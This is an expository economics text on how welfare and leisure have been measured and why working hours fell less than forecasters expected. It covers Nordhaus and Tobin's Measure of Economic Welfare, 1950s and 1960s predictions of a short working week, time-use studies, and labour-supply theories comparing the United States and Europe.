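Critics had shown that GNP was a poor measure of welfare, but not that a better measure would lead to different conclusions about growth. To find out whether it would, William Nordhaus and James Tobin built a Measure of Economic Welfare (MEW) for the United States from 1929 to 1965, which later welfare indices took as a model. Jorgenson (2018), in *Production and Welfare*, describes their work as an answer to the challenge Kuznets had posed.

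MEW estimates everything households consume in a year, whether or not they pay for it. Sustainable MEW is the amount they could consume while investing enough for consumption per person to keep growing at the pace of technological progress. These are the steps from GNP to sustainable MEW, using Nordhaus and Tobin's figures in billions of dollars at 1958 prices.

| | 1929 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross national product | 203.6 | 617.8 |
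| Wear on buildings and machines | −20.0 | −54.7 |
| **Net national product** | **183.6** | **563.1** |
| Government spending on defence, police and the like | −6.7 | −63.2 |
| Commuting and personal business costs | −10.3 | −30.9 |
| Leisure | +339.5 | +626.9 |
| Unpaid work | +85.7 | +295.4 |
| Drawbacks of city life | −12.5 | −34.6 |
| Services of household goods and public buildings | +29.7 | +78.9 |
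| Wear on other capital, including education and health | −19.3 | −92.7 |
| Investment needed to keep up growth | −46.1 | −101.8 |
| **Sustainable MEW** | **543.6** | **1,241.1** |

Defence accounts for most of the rise in government deductions. Annual military spending had grown about a hundredfold since 1929, and Nordhaus and Tobin thought it obvious that the nation's security had not grown as much. They attributed the extra spending to a more hostile world and better weapons.

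Nordhaus and Tobin treated education and medical care as investments, whose benefits show up later in higher wages. To avoid counting those benefits twice, they assumed that schooling and health give people no direct satisfaction. They called this assumption "admittedly extreme", and it probably makes their measure of economic welfare (MEW) grow too slowly.

Nordhaus and Tobin made a deduction for city life because they reasoned that people will put up with crowding, noise and dirt only if they earn more. Using the 1960 census, they compared family incomes across counties in seven states and estimated how much higher incomes were in populous and urban places, after allowing for schooling, age, migration and other differences. The premium came to about 8% of the average family's disposable income in 1965. It had been about as large, relative to income, in 1929, so deducting it hardly changed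 the growth rate.

This does little to answer Mishan. Nordhaus and Tobin had data for a single year and applied the same premium to every other year, so their method could not detect whether cities had become dirtier or noisier, or whether damage had affected town and country alike. They made no deduction for the depletion of clean air and water because they had no estimate of its value, though they did not believe it would be significant.

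### How much depended on leisure

Leisure makes up more than 60% of Nordhaus and Tobin's Measure of Economic Welfare in 1929 and half in 1965, so the result depends largely on how leisure is valued. They valued an hour of free time at the wage a person could have earned by working. A factory worker earned $0.56 an hour in 1929 and $2.61 in 1965. To compare the two years, they had to decide how much of that increase was a real gain in the value of leisure.

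If an hour of rest was worth the same in 1965 as in 1929, the whole increase in its dollar value was a change in price, and only extra hours count as a gain. But consumer prices had only about doubled, so the 1965 wage bought about 2.4 times as much. If an hour of leisure had improved at the same pace as an hour of work, its real value was also about 2.4 times as high. Nordhaus and Tobin thought the first view suited daydreaming and lounging, and the second suited leisure with televisions, boats and cars. They faced the same choice for housework, where they thought household machines had clearly made each hour more productive. They calculated three variants and preferred B, which counted productivity gains in housework but not in leisure.

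| Per person | 1965 level (1929 = 100) | Growth per year, 1929–65 | Growth per year, 1947–65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net national product | 188 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| MEW, A: neither leisure nor unpaid work became more productive | 119 | 0.5% | −0.1% |
| MEW, B: only unpaid work did | 143 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| MEW, C: both did | 226 | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Nordhaus and Tobin concluded that the progress in the national accounts was "not just a myth that evaporates" under a better measure. All three variants of their measure grew over the whole period, but at rates ranging from less than a third of the growth rate of net national product to well above it. Their data don't show which variant is correct. They judged that their figures for leisure and unpaid work had about ten times the percentage error of GNP.

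Leisure accounts for the whole gap in growth between variant B and net national product. Without leisure, sustainable MEW grew by 88% per person between 1929 and 1965, the same as net national product. The growing value of unpaid work roughly offset the deductions for defence, commuting and cities. That growth is largely assumed, because Nordhaus and Tobin had no figures on changes in housework and supposed that each group of people did the same hours every year.

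The treatment of leisure also produces an odd result for the Depression. Net national product per person was 22% lower in 1935 than in 1929, but actual MEW per person (variant B, before any adjustment for investment) was 8% higher. Nordhaus and Tobin gave no value to the working hours that unemployed people had lost, but they counted the shorter weeks of people who still had jobs as extra leisure worth the full wage, even though many of these workers had wanted more work. If they had also given no value to the ordinary free time of the unemployed, MEW for 1935 would have been 10% lower, slightly below its 1929 level. They advised readers to compare only years with similar employment, such as 1929 and 1965.

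The slow growth after 1947 is harder to dismiss, because economic growth became a policy goal in those years. Part of it comes from an unusual starting point. The adjustment for necessary investment, normally a deduction of tens of billions of dollars, was slightly positive in 1947, which inflated sustainable MEW that year. Growth in actual MEW per person slowed much less, from 1.2% a year before 1947 to 0.8% after it. But leisure per person, as variant B values it, did not grow between 1947 and 1965. One reason is that Nordhaus and Tobin gave no value to the time of children under 14, whose share of the population rose in the baby boom. The other is that working hours had almost stopped falling. People with jobs gained 6.3 hours of leisure a week between 1929 and 1947, and only 2.4 more by 1965.

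## Since 1945: The expected leisure society and what happened to working hours

American working hours had almost stopped falling by the late 1940s, but forecasters of the next two decades expected them to drop much further, and by the 1960s some worried about what people would do with so much leisure. These are some of their forecasts for the American working week, several taken from Angry Bear's *May Day* (2017).

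| Year | Forecaster | Working week | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | A labour economist in the New York Times | 20 hours, then 10 | 1990, then 2050 |
| 1954 | Fortune magazine | 32 hours | About 1979 |
| 1957 | First National City Bank of New York | 32 hours | 1988 |
| 1961 | Clyde Dankert, writer on working time | 30 hours | 1980 |
| 1967 | Sebastian de Grazia, political scientist | 31 hours, perhaps 21 | 2000 |

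### The four-day week

In July 1954 the editor Daniel Seligman tried to predict in *Fortune* when a four-day week of about 32 hours would arrive, in a passage reprinted in EconoSpeak's *Rates of Growth and the Four-Day Week* (2015). He estimated that since 1929 American workers had taken about 60% of the gains from productivity as income and 40% as leisure. If productivity grew by 2% to 3% a year and workers kept dividing the gains this way, he expected the 32-hour week to spread through the whole non-farm economy in about 25 years.

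In the middle of Seligman's range, productivity grows by 2.5% a year and two fifths of that goes into shorter hours:

0.4 × 2.5% = 1% a year

40 hours × 0.99^22 ≈ 32 hours

Reaching a four-day week would therefore take about 22 years, or 28 years at 2% growth and 19 years at 3%.

Productivity grew as Seligman had assumed, by 2.4% a year between 1954 and 1979 according to Angry Bear. By Seligman's rule, the working week should have fallen to about 31 hours by 1979. Leete-Guy and Schor (1992) report in *The Great American Time Squeeze* that employed men actually worked 42.3 hours a week that year and employed women 35.3. Both figures were almost the same as in 1969.

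Seligman went wrong with the 40% figure because he treated what was largely a single drop in working hours as a steady rate of decline. His quarter-century began just before the Depression, when hours fell sharply, and ended several years after they had levelled off.

First National City Bank used the years from 1909 to 1941 instead and estimated that the four-day week would take 31 years to arrive, which implies that workers would take a little under 30% of the gains as time off. It said the wait could fall to eight years if workers gave up all pay rises. Seligman also noted that workers could have the four-day week sooner if they accepted smaller rises, and he thought taxes might persuade them to do so. A union man told him that the government could take back part of a raise, but "they haven't yet figured out a way to tax your day off".

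The four-day week briefly became a campaign promise. In 1956 Vice President Richard Nixon, running for re-election with President Dwight Eisenhower, said it was "not far distant". He called such prospects projections of the gains of the past four years, not "dreams or idle boasts", according to The Intercept's *Four Days a Week*. Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, telegraphed the administration to ask for a legislative programme to bring it about. Nixon replied that "mere artificial legislation" would not achieve this and that labour, management, government and research would have to work together. Eisenhower endorsed this reply, as Naked Capitalism's *Why You Can't Have a Shorter Workweek* (2017) recounts. In 1960, when he was running for president, Nixon told a caller to a televised campaign event that the 32-hour week "just isn't a possibility at the present time", according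 to Jewish World Review.

### The "22-hour week by 1985"

In 1964 Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, largely because people feared that machines were causing unemployment. Its 14 members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and the head of IBM. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the Commission put productivity growth since 1947 at about 3% a year, up from 2% in the previous 35 years. It wrote that the country "should, and no doubt will" use part of the gains to add to leisure, which could mean longer holidays, earlier or gradual retirement, sabbaticals or shorter hours.

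But the Commission gave no figure for the future working week, although President Lyndon Johnson had specifically asked it to consider how long people should work over a day, a week, a year and a lifetime. After many hours of debate, the members reported that they could not agree on any meaningful recommendation. They decided that even setting out their differences would serve no useful purpose.

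The best-known number from these years is a 22-hour week by 1985, which later writers often describe as a prediction that experts made to the Senate. It most likely comes from the economists Juanita Kreps and Joseph Spengler, who wrote a study for the Commission, *The Leisure Component of Economic Growth*. Kreps also testified in June 1967 at a Senate hearing on retirement, which the Special Committee on Aging published as *Retirement and the Individual*.

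Simple arithmetic gives the same number. If productivity grows by 3% a year for 20 years and people take the whole gain as time off, then

40 hours ÷ 1.03^20 ≈ 22 hours

A worker in 1985 would produce exactly as much in a week as a worker in 1965, and earn no more. So the figure makes sense as a calculation of what growth would allow, but not as a forecast, because neither the Commission nor Seligman expected Americans to forgo every pay rise for two decades. Writers have tended to miss this distinction. Leete-Guy and Schor, for example, write that "predictions" had put the week at 20 hours by the 1980s.

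Kreps considered when people would take their leisure as well as how much they would have. In *Lifetime Allocation of Work and Leisure*, Kreps (1968) observed that Americans were increasingly retiring before 65, while workers in Britain, West Germany, Sweden and Switzerland showed no comparable trend. She suggested that it might be better to spread the extra leisure over working life, through longer holidays, retraining and shorter working weeks.

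### Forecasts of a society without work

Other forecasters expected work to disappear for most people. Time's 1966 survey *The Futurists* cites an estimate that only 10% of Americans would be working in 2000, down from 40% in 1966. The rest would "have to be paid to be idle", and by another estimate even families without work would receive $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars. The futurist Herman Kahn expected a pleasure-seeking society full of "wholesome degeneracy".

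John Fisher, of the research group Tempo, told Time magazine that by 1984 people would spend a third of their lives in education, a third at work and a third in retirement. He also predicted, wrongly, that there would not be enough work to go round. Most of the later fall in American working time was among the young and the old, as he expected.

De Grazia was gloomier. According to a 1967 newspaper article in Gizmodo's *16-Hour Work Week by Year 2020 (1967)*, he feared that forced free time would bring boredom, idleness and violence, and that people still doing simple jobs would become a politically inferior class. The standard figures showed the working week falling from 70 hours in 1850 to 39. But according to Archives of the Century, he argued in his book *Of Time, Work, and Leisure* that the demands of modern life had absorbed much of the difference. Economists later found that this was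 a serious problem in measuring leisure.

### Annual hours in four countries

Annual working hours fell in all the large rich countries after the war, but by very different amounts. According to the OECD, the average worker in the United States, Britain and West Germany worked roughly 1,900 to 2,000 hours in 1970, compared with about 2,240 in Japan. By 2023 the average was about 1,800 hours in the United States, 1,610 in Japan, 1,520 in Britain and 1,340 in Germany. Hours had fallen by about 5% in the United States, a fifth or more in Britain, more than a quarter in Japan and almost a third in Germany.

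The gap in annual working hours between the United States and Germany is now about 460 hours, or more than eleven 40-hour weeks. The two countries have similar productivity. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) puts output per hour at €55 to €60 in the United States, Germany, France and Sweden, and concludes that the United States has 20% to 30% more output per person than the leading European countries only because its people work longer.

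The averages include part-time workers, so they can fall even when nobody works less. If three people each work 1,700 hours a year and a fourth, who had no paid job before, starts one of 900 hours, the average falls to 1,500, although the four together work more. Germany has many part-time workers, so its low average of 1,340 hours understates how long full-time employees there work. The OECD also warns that national sources differ too much for precise comparisons of levels, and recommends the figures mainly for trends.

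### A century of leisure in the United States

To measure whether people have gained leisure, researchers have to include people without paid jobs and subtract unpaid work as well as paid work. Ramey and Francis (2009) did this for the United States from 1900 to 2005 in *A Century of Work and Leisure*. From the 168 hours in a week, they subtracted 77 for sleeping, eating and washing, then the time spent on paid work, school, housework and travel. They counted the rest as leisure.

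For paid work, they used national estimates of Americans' total working hours, including soldiers' hours and unpaid work on family farms. They split this total by age and sex using census data and, for recent decades, a monthly household survey. To estimate time at school, they multiplied the share of young people enrolled by the days they attended and the hours they spent each day in class and on homework. They added 10% to work and school time for travel.

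Hours of housework were harder to estimate. From 1965, people kept diaries of their day for national surveys. The estimates for earlier years rely on smaller diary studies, the first from 1912, most of which covered housewives. The results were adjusted to match the population in the number and ages of children and in women's schooling.

Ramey and Francis also had to decide which unpaid activities were work. They asked whether a household could pay someone else to do the activity, whether people needed to do it to maintain their standard of living, and whether people enjoyed it less than their jobs. In a 1985 survey, Americans rated their enjoyment of paid work at 7 out of 10, laundry at 4.8 and playing with their children at 8.8. Ramey and Francis therefore counted laundry and most childcare as housework, and playing with children as leisure.

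These are their results in hours per week, averaged over everyone aged 14 and over and over the whole year.

| | 1900 | 1930 | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 27.7 | 24.5 | 20.4 | 23.0 |
| School | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Travel to work and school | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Housework and childcare | 22.8 | 22.7 | 20.8 | 22.2 |
| Sleep, meals and washing (assumed) | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
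| **Leisure** | **36.9** | **39.5** | **44.3** | **40.6** |

Americans' leisure rose by about four hours a week between 1900 and 2005. From 1930, the year of Keynes's forecast, to 2005, it rose by only one hour, while productivity rose to 5.6 times its 1930 level. The size of the gain since 1930 depends on the end year, because Americans had gained almost five hours by 1980 and then lost most of them by 2005.

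The average worker's week shrank from 53 hours to less than 38, but more people took jobs, which offset some of the decline in hours per person. The share of people aged 14 and over who were employed rose from 55% in 1900 to 64% in 2005. Among people aged 25 to 54, men's paid work fell from 49 hours a week to 37, but women's rose from 8 to 26, and the average for the whole group went up slightly.

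Between 1900 and 2005, women aged 25 to 54 cut their housework from 50 hours a week to 31, while men of that age increased theirs from 4 to 17. Overall, this age group had 32.5 hours of leisure a week in 1900 and 32.2 in 2005.

Teenagers' time shifted from work to school. In 1900, people aged 14 to 17 worked an average of 21 hours a week and studied for 6. By 2005, they worked 3 hours and studied for 24. Only people aged 65 and over gained a lot of leisure. Theirs rose from 48 hours a week to 62, because most of them stopped working.

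Longer lives added more leisure than shorter working hours did. Ramey and Francis estimated that an American born in 1890 who reached the age of 14 could expect about 96,000 hours of leisure over the rest of their life. For someone born in 2000, the figure was about 143,000, nearly 50% more. But leisure's share of all the hours in those lives rose only from 24% to 26%.

The early estimates are uncertain, especially for teenagers without jobs and for old people's housework. When Ramey and Francis made five extreme assumptions that all reduced leisure at the start of the century, their estimate for that period fell by three hours a week. They thought equally extreme assumptions in the other direction could raise it by at least two. This would put the gain since 1900 between about two and seven hours, still far below what Keynes expected. The quality of the hours is harder to account for. Ramey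 and Francis acknowledge that office work may be more pleasant than factory work was in 1900, and that appliances made housework much less tiring even where they did not save time, but their totals measure only the number of hours.

### Why other researchers found more leisure, or less

*The Great American Time Squeeze*, by Leete-Guy and Schor, became part of a popular argument that Americans were overworked. It found that "fully employed" Americans worked 138 more hours a year in 1989 than in 1969, mostly because they worked more weeks. But this group excludes everyone who wanted more work and could not find it, a category whose share of the labour force had doubled to 14.5%.

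Leete-Guy and Schor's figures for all adults show a much smaller increase. Paid work rose by 86 hours a year and housework fell by 60, so total work rose by 26 hours a year, or half an hour a week. Ramey and Francis's tables give a similar result, with average leisure falling by 0.3 hours a week between 1970 and 1990. The larger number applies to people with secure jobs and does not show that Americans in general lost much leisure.

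Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst reached a more positive conclusion in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*. Using five decades of time diaries, they found that leisure rose by 6 to 8 hours a week for men and 4 to 8 for women between 1965 and 2003. They compared this to an extra 5 to 10 weeks of holiday a year. Men gained mainly because they did less paid work, and women because they did less housework.

Ramey and Francis give three reasons why the two studies differ. They count most childcare as work, while Aguiar and Hurst's broader definitions of leisure include it. They do not count workplace meals as work in the early surveys. Counting those meals makes the 1965 working week look longer and the later fall look bigger. They also take paid hours from household surveys, which ask people how long they work, instead of from diaries.

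They say their own estimates for people aged 18 to 64 imply "somewhat smaller increases" in leisure than Aguiar and Hurst's. The gap looks wider in their tables. People aged 25 to 54, by far the largest part of that group, had 34.2 hours of leisure a week in 1960, 34.8 in 1970 and 32.2 in 2005.

For men, how studies count paid work probably matters more than how they count childcare. The Heritage Foundation's *Upwards Leisure Mobility* reports that in Aguiar and Hurst's data, men's paid work, including commuting, fell by 11.6 hours a week after 1965. In Ramey and Francis's tables, paid work by men aged 25 to 54 fell by only about 4 hours a week between 1960 and 2005. The age groups differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap.

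Diaries are usually better for measuring a single day, because people remember long weeks badly. One comparison found that people who said they worked 75 hours or more a week overstated their hours by about 25, according to Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014). Overstatement affects a trend only if it changes over time, though, and there were few early diary surveys. So Americans probably gained some leisure after 1965, but how much is uncertain. Even the highest of these estimates, 8 hours a week, only matches the gain Seligman expected by 1979. Not everyone gained leisure, either, as the same article cites a study in which highly educated men lost 1.2 hours a week between 1985 and 2007.

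### Two centuries of working hours worldwide

Andreescu and colleagues, at the World Inequality Lab in Paris, estimated working hours from 1800 to 2025 in 57 countries and regions that together cover the world. Average annual hours fell from about 3,200 to 2,100 per worker, and from 2,100 to 1,300 per person aged 15 to 64. Most of the fall happened between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were growing. Hours fell furthest in Europe, where the average worker now works about 1,600 hours a year. Over the whole period, output per hour rose about 24-fold, from €0.7 to €16 in today's prices.

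To relate the two, they estimated an elasticity, the percentage by which hours change when productivity rises by 1%. Their main figure is −0.15, so a 1% rise in productivity goes with a fall of 0.15% in hours. For a 24-fold rise in productivity this gives

24^(−0.15) ≈ 0.62

or a fall in hours of 38%. With unchanged hours, output per person would have become 24 times as large. It became only about 15 times as large. Andreescu and colleagues therefore say that people used 35% to 40% of the rise in productivity for shorter hours and the rest for more output.

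The World Inequality Lab's percentage looks like Seligman's 40%, but the two measure different things. In Seligman's calculation, a 1% rise in productivity shortened the week by 0.4%, whereas in the worldwide series it shortened working time by only 0.15%. If productivity doubles, a 40-hour week falls to about 30 hours under Seligman's rule and to 36 under the Lab's elasticity. With productivity growing at 2.5% a year, the four-day week would take about 60 years at the Lab's elasticity, instead of 22 under Seligman's rule. The Lab's percentage is high because it covers two centuries of growth, and the same elasticity would give a much lower percentage over a shorter period.

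The nineteenth-century figures are also weak. Before 1960 the series depends mostly on surveys of manufacturing. Andreescu and colleagues defend this by noting that since 1960 manufacturing hours have followed the same trend as hours elsewhere, and have usually been only an hour or two a week longer. But Ramey and Francis report a much larger gap in the United States in 1900, when the scheduled factory week was about 59 hours, while farm workers averaged 46 and government employees 36. If other countries were similar, the series exaggerates how long people used to work, and so how much hours have fallen. It also covers only work that counts towards GDP. There were no national time-use surveys before the 1960s, so nobody can say how much of the time saved worldwide went into housework.

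Andreescu and colleagues also set out several possible paths to 2100, which they don't present as predictions. If each country's productivity keeps growing as it did from 1990 to 2025, output per hour will reach about €150 in North America and Oceania but only €9 in sub-Saharan Africa. In their preferred scenario, all regions converge on roughly €100 an hour, workers average about 1,000 hours a year (about 21 hours a week with five weeks' holiday), and men and women share paid work and housework equally. Output per person would be €50,000 to €55,000, over 30% above today's level in North America and Oceania. In a less ambitious version, workers average 1,260 hours a year and output per person is €60,000 to €65,000.

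The preferred scenario would require large changes in both productivity and hours. Productivity in sub-Saharan Africa would have to grow by 4.5% a year for 75 years, about as fast as in East Asia since 1990. Andreescu and colleagues argue that the cut in hours is close to what people achieved in the past, particularly between 1860 and 1980. But by their own elasticity, a rise in output per hour from €16 to €100 would reduce average hours from 2,100 to about 1,600, not 1,000.

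## Why working hours fell less than forecast

The forecasters of the 1930s and 1950s were roughly right about productivity but overestimated how much of the gains people would take as free time. Some economists think people preferred the extra income. Others think workers had little say because employers and governments set their hours.

### The two effects of higher pay

Higher pay lets people afford to work fewer hours, which economists call the income effect. It also encourages them to work longer through the substitution effect, because each free hour costs them more in lost earnings.

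Suppose that Anna has 100 hours a week to divide between work and leisure. At $20 an hour, she works 40 hours and earns $800. Economists often describe preferences like hers with the formula

satisfaction = ln(spending) + 1.5 × ln(hours of leisure)

Suppose an uncle starts giving Anna $800 a week. She is much better off, but a free hour still costs her $20, so only the income effect operates. She cuts her working week from 40 hours to 16, according to the formula. Now suppose that, instead of the gift, her wage doubles to $40. At her old hours she would have the same $1,600 a week as with the gift, but a free hour now costs her $40, and the formula gives a working week of 40 hours. The income effect reduces her week by 24 hours, and the substitution effect adds all 24 back.

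The economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, in a passage quoted by Econlib, suggest that the behaviour of British gentlemen misled Keynes. Gentlemen lived on income from land and investments, so they could take time off without losing much of it. Most people who grew richer after 1930 did so through higher pay, so each hour they took off meant giving up more income than before.

### From constant hours to slowly falling hours

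The two effects cancel exactly in Anna's case because of the logarithm. When her wage doubles, an extra hour of work earns her twice as much, but she is spending twice as much, so each extra dollar is worth half as much to her. The reward for an hour's work is therefore unchanged, and she works the same number of hours.

Economists designed the standard model of long-run growth so that output, wages and consumption grow at steady rates while hours stay constant, as hours per person roughly had in the United States since the Second World War. In 1988 King, Plosser and Rebelo worked out which preferences allow this. If people have such preferences, growth alone will never reduce the working week to 15 hours.

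Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that the postwar United States was an exception to the long decline in working hours. In 25 countries, hours per person fell by a little under 0.5% a year between 1870 and 1998. American hours per person held steady after the war only because more people took jobs; hours per worker kept falling slowly.

They therefore looked for preferences under which growth is steady but hours fall at a constant rate. In one simple case, the value of an extra dollar falls faster than under the logarithm as spending rises, and each extra hour of work is harder to bear the longer the week already is. People add hours until the pay for one more is only just worth the effort:

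wage × spending^(−1.5) = k × hours

Here *k* is a constant. If people spend what they earn, spending equals wage × hours, and rearranging gives

hours = constant × wage^(−0.2)

Each 1% rise in pay then shortens hours by about 0.2%. Boppart and Krusell chose this figure to fit the long-run averages, in which productivity grew by about 2% a year and hours fell by about 0.4%. For an eightfold rise in output per hour, it implies

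47 hours × 8^(−0.2) ≈ 31 hours

If output per hour rose eightfold, each 1% of productivity growth would have to shorten the week by about 0.55% to bring it down to 15 hours. But Keynes's eightfold rise was in output per person, which requires a larger rise in output per hour when people work less. If hours kept falling at the historical rate relative to productivity, output per hour would have to rise about 13-fold, and the week would fall to 28 hours. Reaching 15 hours would require a fall of about 0.35% for each 1% of productivity growth, still well above the historical rate.

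American working hours fell by even less than this. Output per hour rose 5.6-fold between 1930 and 2005, which at an elasticity of 0.2 should have cut the working week to about 33 hours. Friedman puts the actual week at 39.2 hours in 2007.

The 0.2 comes from the past fall in hours, so it summarises that fall without explaining it. Other preferences could produce a similar history. Perhaps poor people work long hours to reach some minimum level of consumption, and as they grow richer this pressure fades and hours level off. Under Boppart and Krusell's preferences, by contrast, hours would keep falling as long as productivity grew. Boppart and Krusell call it an open question whether a minimum consumption need could produce such a long, steady decline.

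Boppart and Krusell's theory also implies that, other things equal, highly paid people work less than badly paid people at any given time. Many economists believe the opposite. Boppart and Krusell cite one study that found the pattern they expect, but they are not sure what the evidence as a whole shows.

### New goods, status and pleasanter work

People may also have kept working because they kept wanting new things. Friedman points out that some new goods become hard to do without once most people have them. Nearly half of American households had a telephone by 1930, and households without one were later cut off from ordinary communication. Cars also became a necessity once cities had spread out on the assumption that people would drive.

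The economist Juliet Schor's *Is There Public Support for Escaping Work-and-Spend?* collects surveys of what Americans thought they needed. Between 1973 and 1992, the share who called a good a necessity rose substantially for seven of nine goods, including dishwashers and second television sets. Americans also said that a family of four needed $19,600 a year to live "in reasonable comfort" in 1978 and $38,000 in 1992, slightly more than the median family income each time. The second result is weak evidence that people wanted more, because consumer prices about doubled over those years, so the amount would have risen even if people had wanted the same things.

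Spending on status, which serves what Keynes called relative needs, could have a similar effect. Some Kellogg's workers gave it as a reason for returning to longer shifts.

People competed for status and got used to luxuries in the nineteenth century too, when hours were falling, so these tendencies alone don't easily explain why hours later fell less than forecast. Friedman therefore treats habit, status and new goods as supporting causes that help explain why people whose incomes rose only a little spent the gain instead of taking time off.

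He makes a similar objection to the idea that people kept working long hours because jobs had become more pleasant. Better jobs should make people want less time off, but the shift to such jobs was well under way long before the 1970s, when the working week stopped getting shorter in Friedman's figures. In 1870 a quarter of American workers were farmers and another fifth were farm labourers, compared with about 1% for both groups together in recent years. The share of professionals and managers rose from under 5% to over a third.

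### Pay that lagged behind productivity

Friedman's main explanation is that the typical American did not receive the gains Keynes expected. In 2013 dollars, the average hourly wage of non-supervisory workers outside farming rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, but had fallen to $20.13 by 2013. Median family income grew by 2.8% a year until 1973 and by only 0.3% a year over the next four decades.

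Output per person kept growing, but more of the income went to high earners and owners of capital. Replacing worn-out and obsolete equipment also took a larger share of output, up from 10% in 1929 to 16% in 2013. A worker whose pay has not risen cannot afford more time off, even if national productivity has grown. Boppart and Krusell also list stagnant median pay as a possible reason for the American exception.

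Lagging pay explains the period after 1973 much better than the one before it. Pay rose by 73% between 1947 and 1973, which at an elasticity of 0.2 would have cut a 40-hour week to about 36 hours. The week did keep shrinking until 1970 in Friedman's series, but on other measures the fall had nearly ended by the late 1940s, when this rapid pay growth was just beginning. Lagging pay also cannot explain the behaviour of people whose pay did rise, such as highly educated men, who lost leisure between 1985 and 2007.

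### Employers' control over hours

All these explanations assume that workers can choose their hours. Schor argues in *Can The North Stop Consumption Growth?* that most cannot. In one American study she cites, only 15% of workers could adjust their hours both up and down. In another, low-income married men wanted to work 21 hours a week on average but worked 39. In 1985, 54% of non-farm employees had a schedule of exactly 40 hours and only 2.3% worked 25 to 29 hours. If people chose freely, their hours would probably vary more.

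Employers have reasons to prefer long weeks. Suppose a firm needs 120 hours of work a week, pays $20 an hour and spends $150 a week on each worker's health insurance. Three people working 40 hours each cost it $2,850, while four people working 30 hours each cost it $3,000. Benefit costs became more important after the war. According to Schor, American fringe benefits, mainly medical care, pensions and paid time off, rose from 17% of wages and salaries in 1955 to 39% in 1992. Employers also pay salaried staff nothing for extra hours. One study found that salaried men who headed households worked 140 hours a year more than similar men on hourly pay, though men willing to work long hours may also be more likely to take salaried jobs.

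In what Schor calls the cycle of work and spend, employers respond to rising productivity by offering higher pay instead of shorter hours. Workers spend the money, get used to their new standard of living and don't want to give it up. When surveyed, they then say they would not accept less pay for less work. Their answer could mean that they wanted these hours from the start, or that they adapted to the hours their employers offered.

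To tell the two apart, Schor compares attitudes to current and future pay. In a 1985 survey, only 8% of American workers wanted fewer hours with less pay, but in 1978, 84% had said they would exchange at least part of a 10% pay rise for free time. Hours did not fall in the following years, even among groups whose pay went up. That supports her argument, although the pay rise was hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing by saying they would trade it. The wording of the questions also matters a great deal. In a 1991 survey, 70% of people earning at least $30,000 said they would like an extra day off each week even if they lost that day's pay, a trade that people attached to their current income should refuse.

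Employers also had power over hours in the nineteenth century, when hours fell, so Schor's account has to include something that changed after that. Two possible changes are the rise in costs per worker and the decline of union pressure. In an interview with Dollars & Sense, Schor said that the main American union federation lost interest in shorter hours in the 1950s, while European unions did not.

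### Taxes or regulation in Europe and the United States

Americans and Europeans worked similar hours in the early 1970s, but by the mid-1990s Americans worked far more. Both had grown rich, so comparing them is a way to test explanations for working hours. Prescott (2004), in *Why do Americans Work So Much More than Europeans?*, compared the seven largest advanced economies and attributed most of the differences in hours to tax rates on labour income, with Italy in the early 1970s as the main exception. In a newspaper article, *Why Do Americans Work More Than Europeans?* (2004), he wrote that working-age Americans worked 50% more than the French and that taxes explained "virtually all of this difference".

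Suppose the government takes 40% of Anna's $20 wage and spends the money on things of no use to her. Her wage has in effect fallen to $12, but she still works 40 hours because the income and substitution effects cancel. Now suppose everyone is like Anna and the government returns the money in equal payments, or as services that people would otherwise have bought. The tax no longer makes people poorer, but a free hour still costs them only $12 in lost pay, so by the same formula they work about 29 hours. High taxes can therefore reduce hours a lot if they pay for a generous welfare state, but might not if they pay for a war.

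Other economists thought Prescott had the wrong cause. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *European Vacation*, some credited work regulations and unions, and others thought that greater inequality gave Americans more reason to work hard to get ahead. Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote made the best-known case for unions and regulation. Even if taxes don't change, a union contract or a law can give everyone longer holidays, which a single employee could rarely obtain.

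The gap in working hours between the United States and other rich countries has since narrowed. *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?* (Birinci, Karabarbounis and See, 2026) gives hours per person of working age in 20 other rich countries as a percentage of the American figure for the same decade.

| | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 95 | 72 | 77 |
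| Germany | 127 | 76 | 83 |
| Italy | 84 | 72 | 79 |
| United Kingdom | 102 | 91 | 99 |
| Average of 20 countries | 99 | 85 | 92 |

By these figures, Americans worked about 40% more than the French in the 1990s, not 50%. About half of the average gap that had opened since the 1970s later closed. It narrowed because a larger share of people in the other countries had jobs, not because those with jobs worked longer.

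Birinci and colleagues used a model of households' decisions to look for the causes of changes in working hours in the United States and seven other countries. Changes in tax rates mattered little except in Sweden. American hours fell mainly because the government offered more benefits to people without jobs, above all Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Elsewhere, hours rose because of higher wages and a lower "disutility of work", meaning that people seemed to mind work less. Birinci and colleagues inferred this disutility from people's hours rather than observing it, so the decline might reflect more pleasant jobs, but also changes in social norms or in the appeal of staying at home.

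In Birinci and colleagues' model, a 10% pay rise lengthens the working hours of a typical employed person by about 0.6% and raises employment by about 3%. In Boppart and Krusell's, the same rise shortens hours by 2%. Birinci and colleagues set these responses to match how hours vary with taxes across countries, whereas Boppart and Krusell fitted theirs to long-run trends. Economists still disagree about whether higher pay makes people work more or less overall, and the answer depends partly on whether differences in taxes cause the differences in hours between countries.

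### Evidence from 160 countries

*Global Working Hours*, a 2025 paper by the economists Amory Gethin and Emmanuel Saez, provides the broadest evidence on that point. It combines labour force surveys from 160 countries with 97% of the world's population, and the data cover more than 20 years in 86 of them. It counts all work that adds to GDP, including unpaid work on family farms but not housework.

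Working hours are only weakly related to national income. The average adult works 23 hours a week in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income countries, according to *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), the NBER's summary of a paper. These averages include people without jobs.

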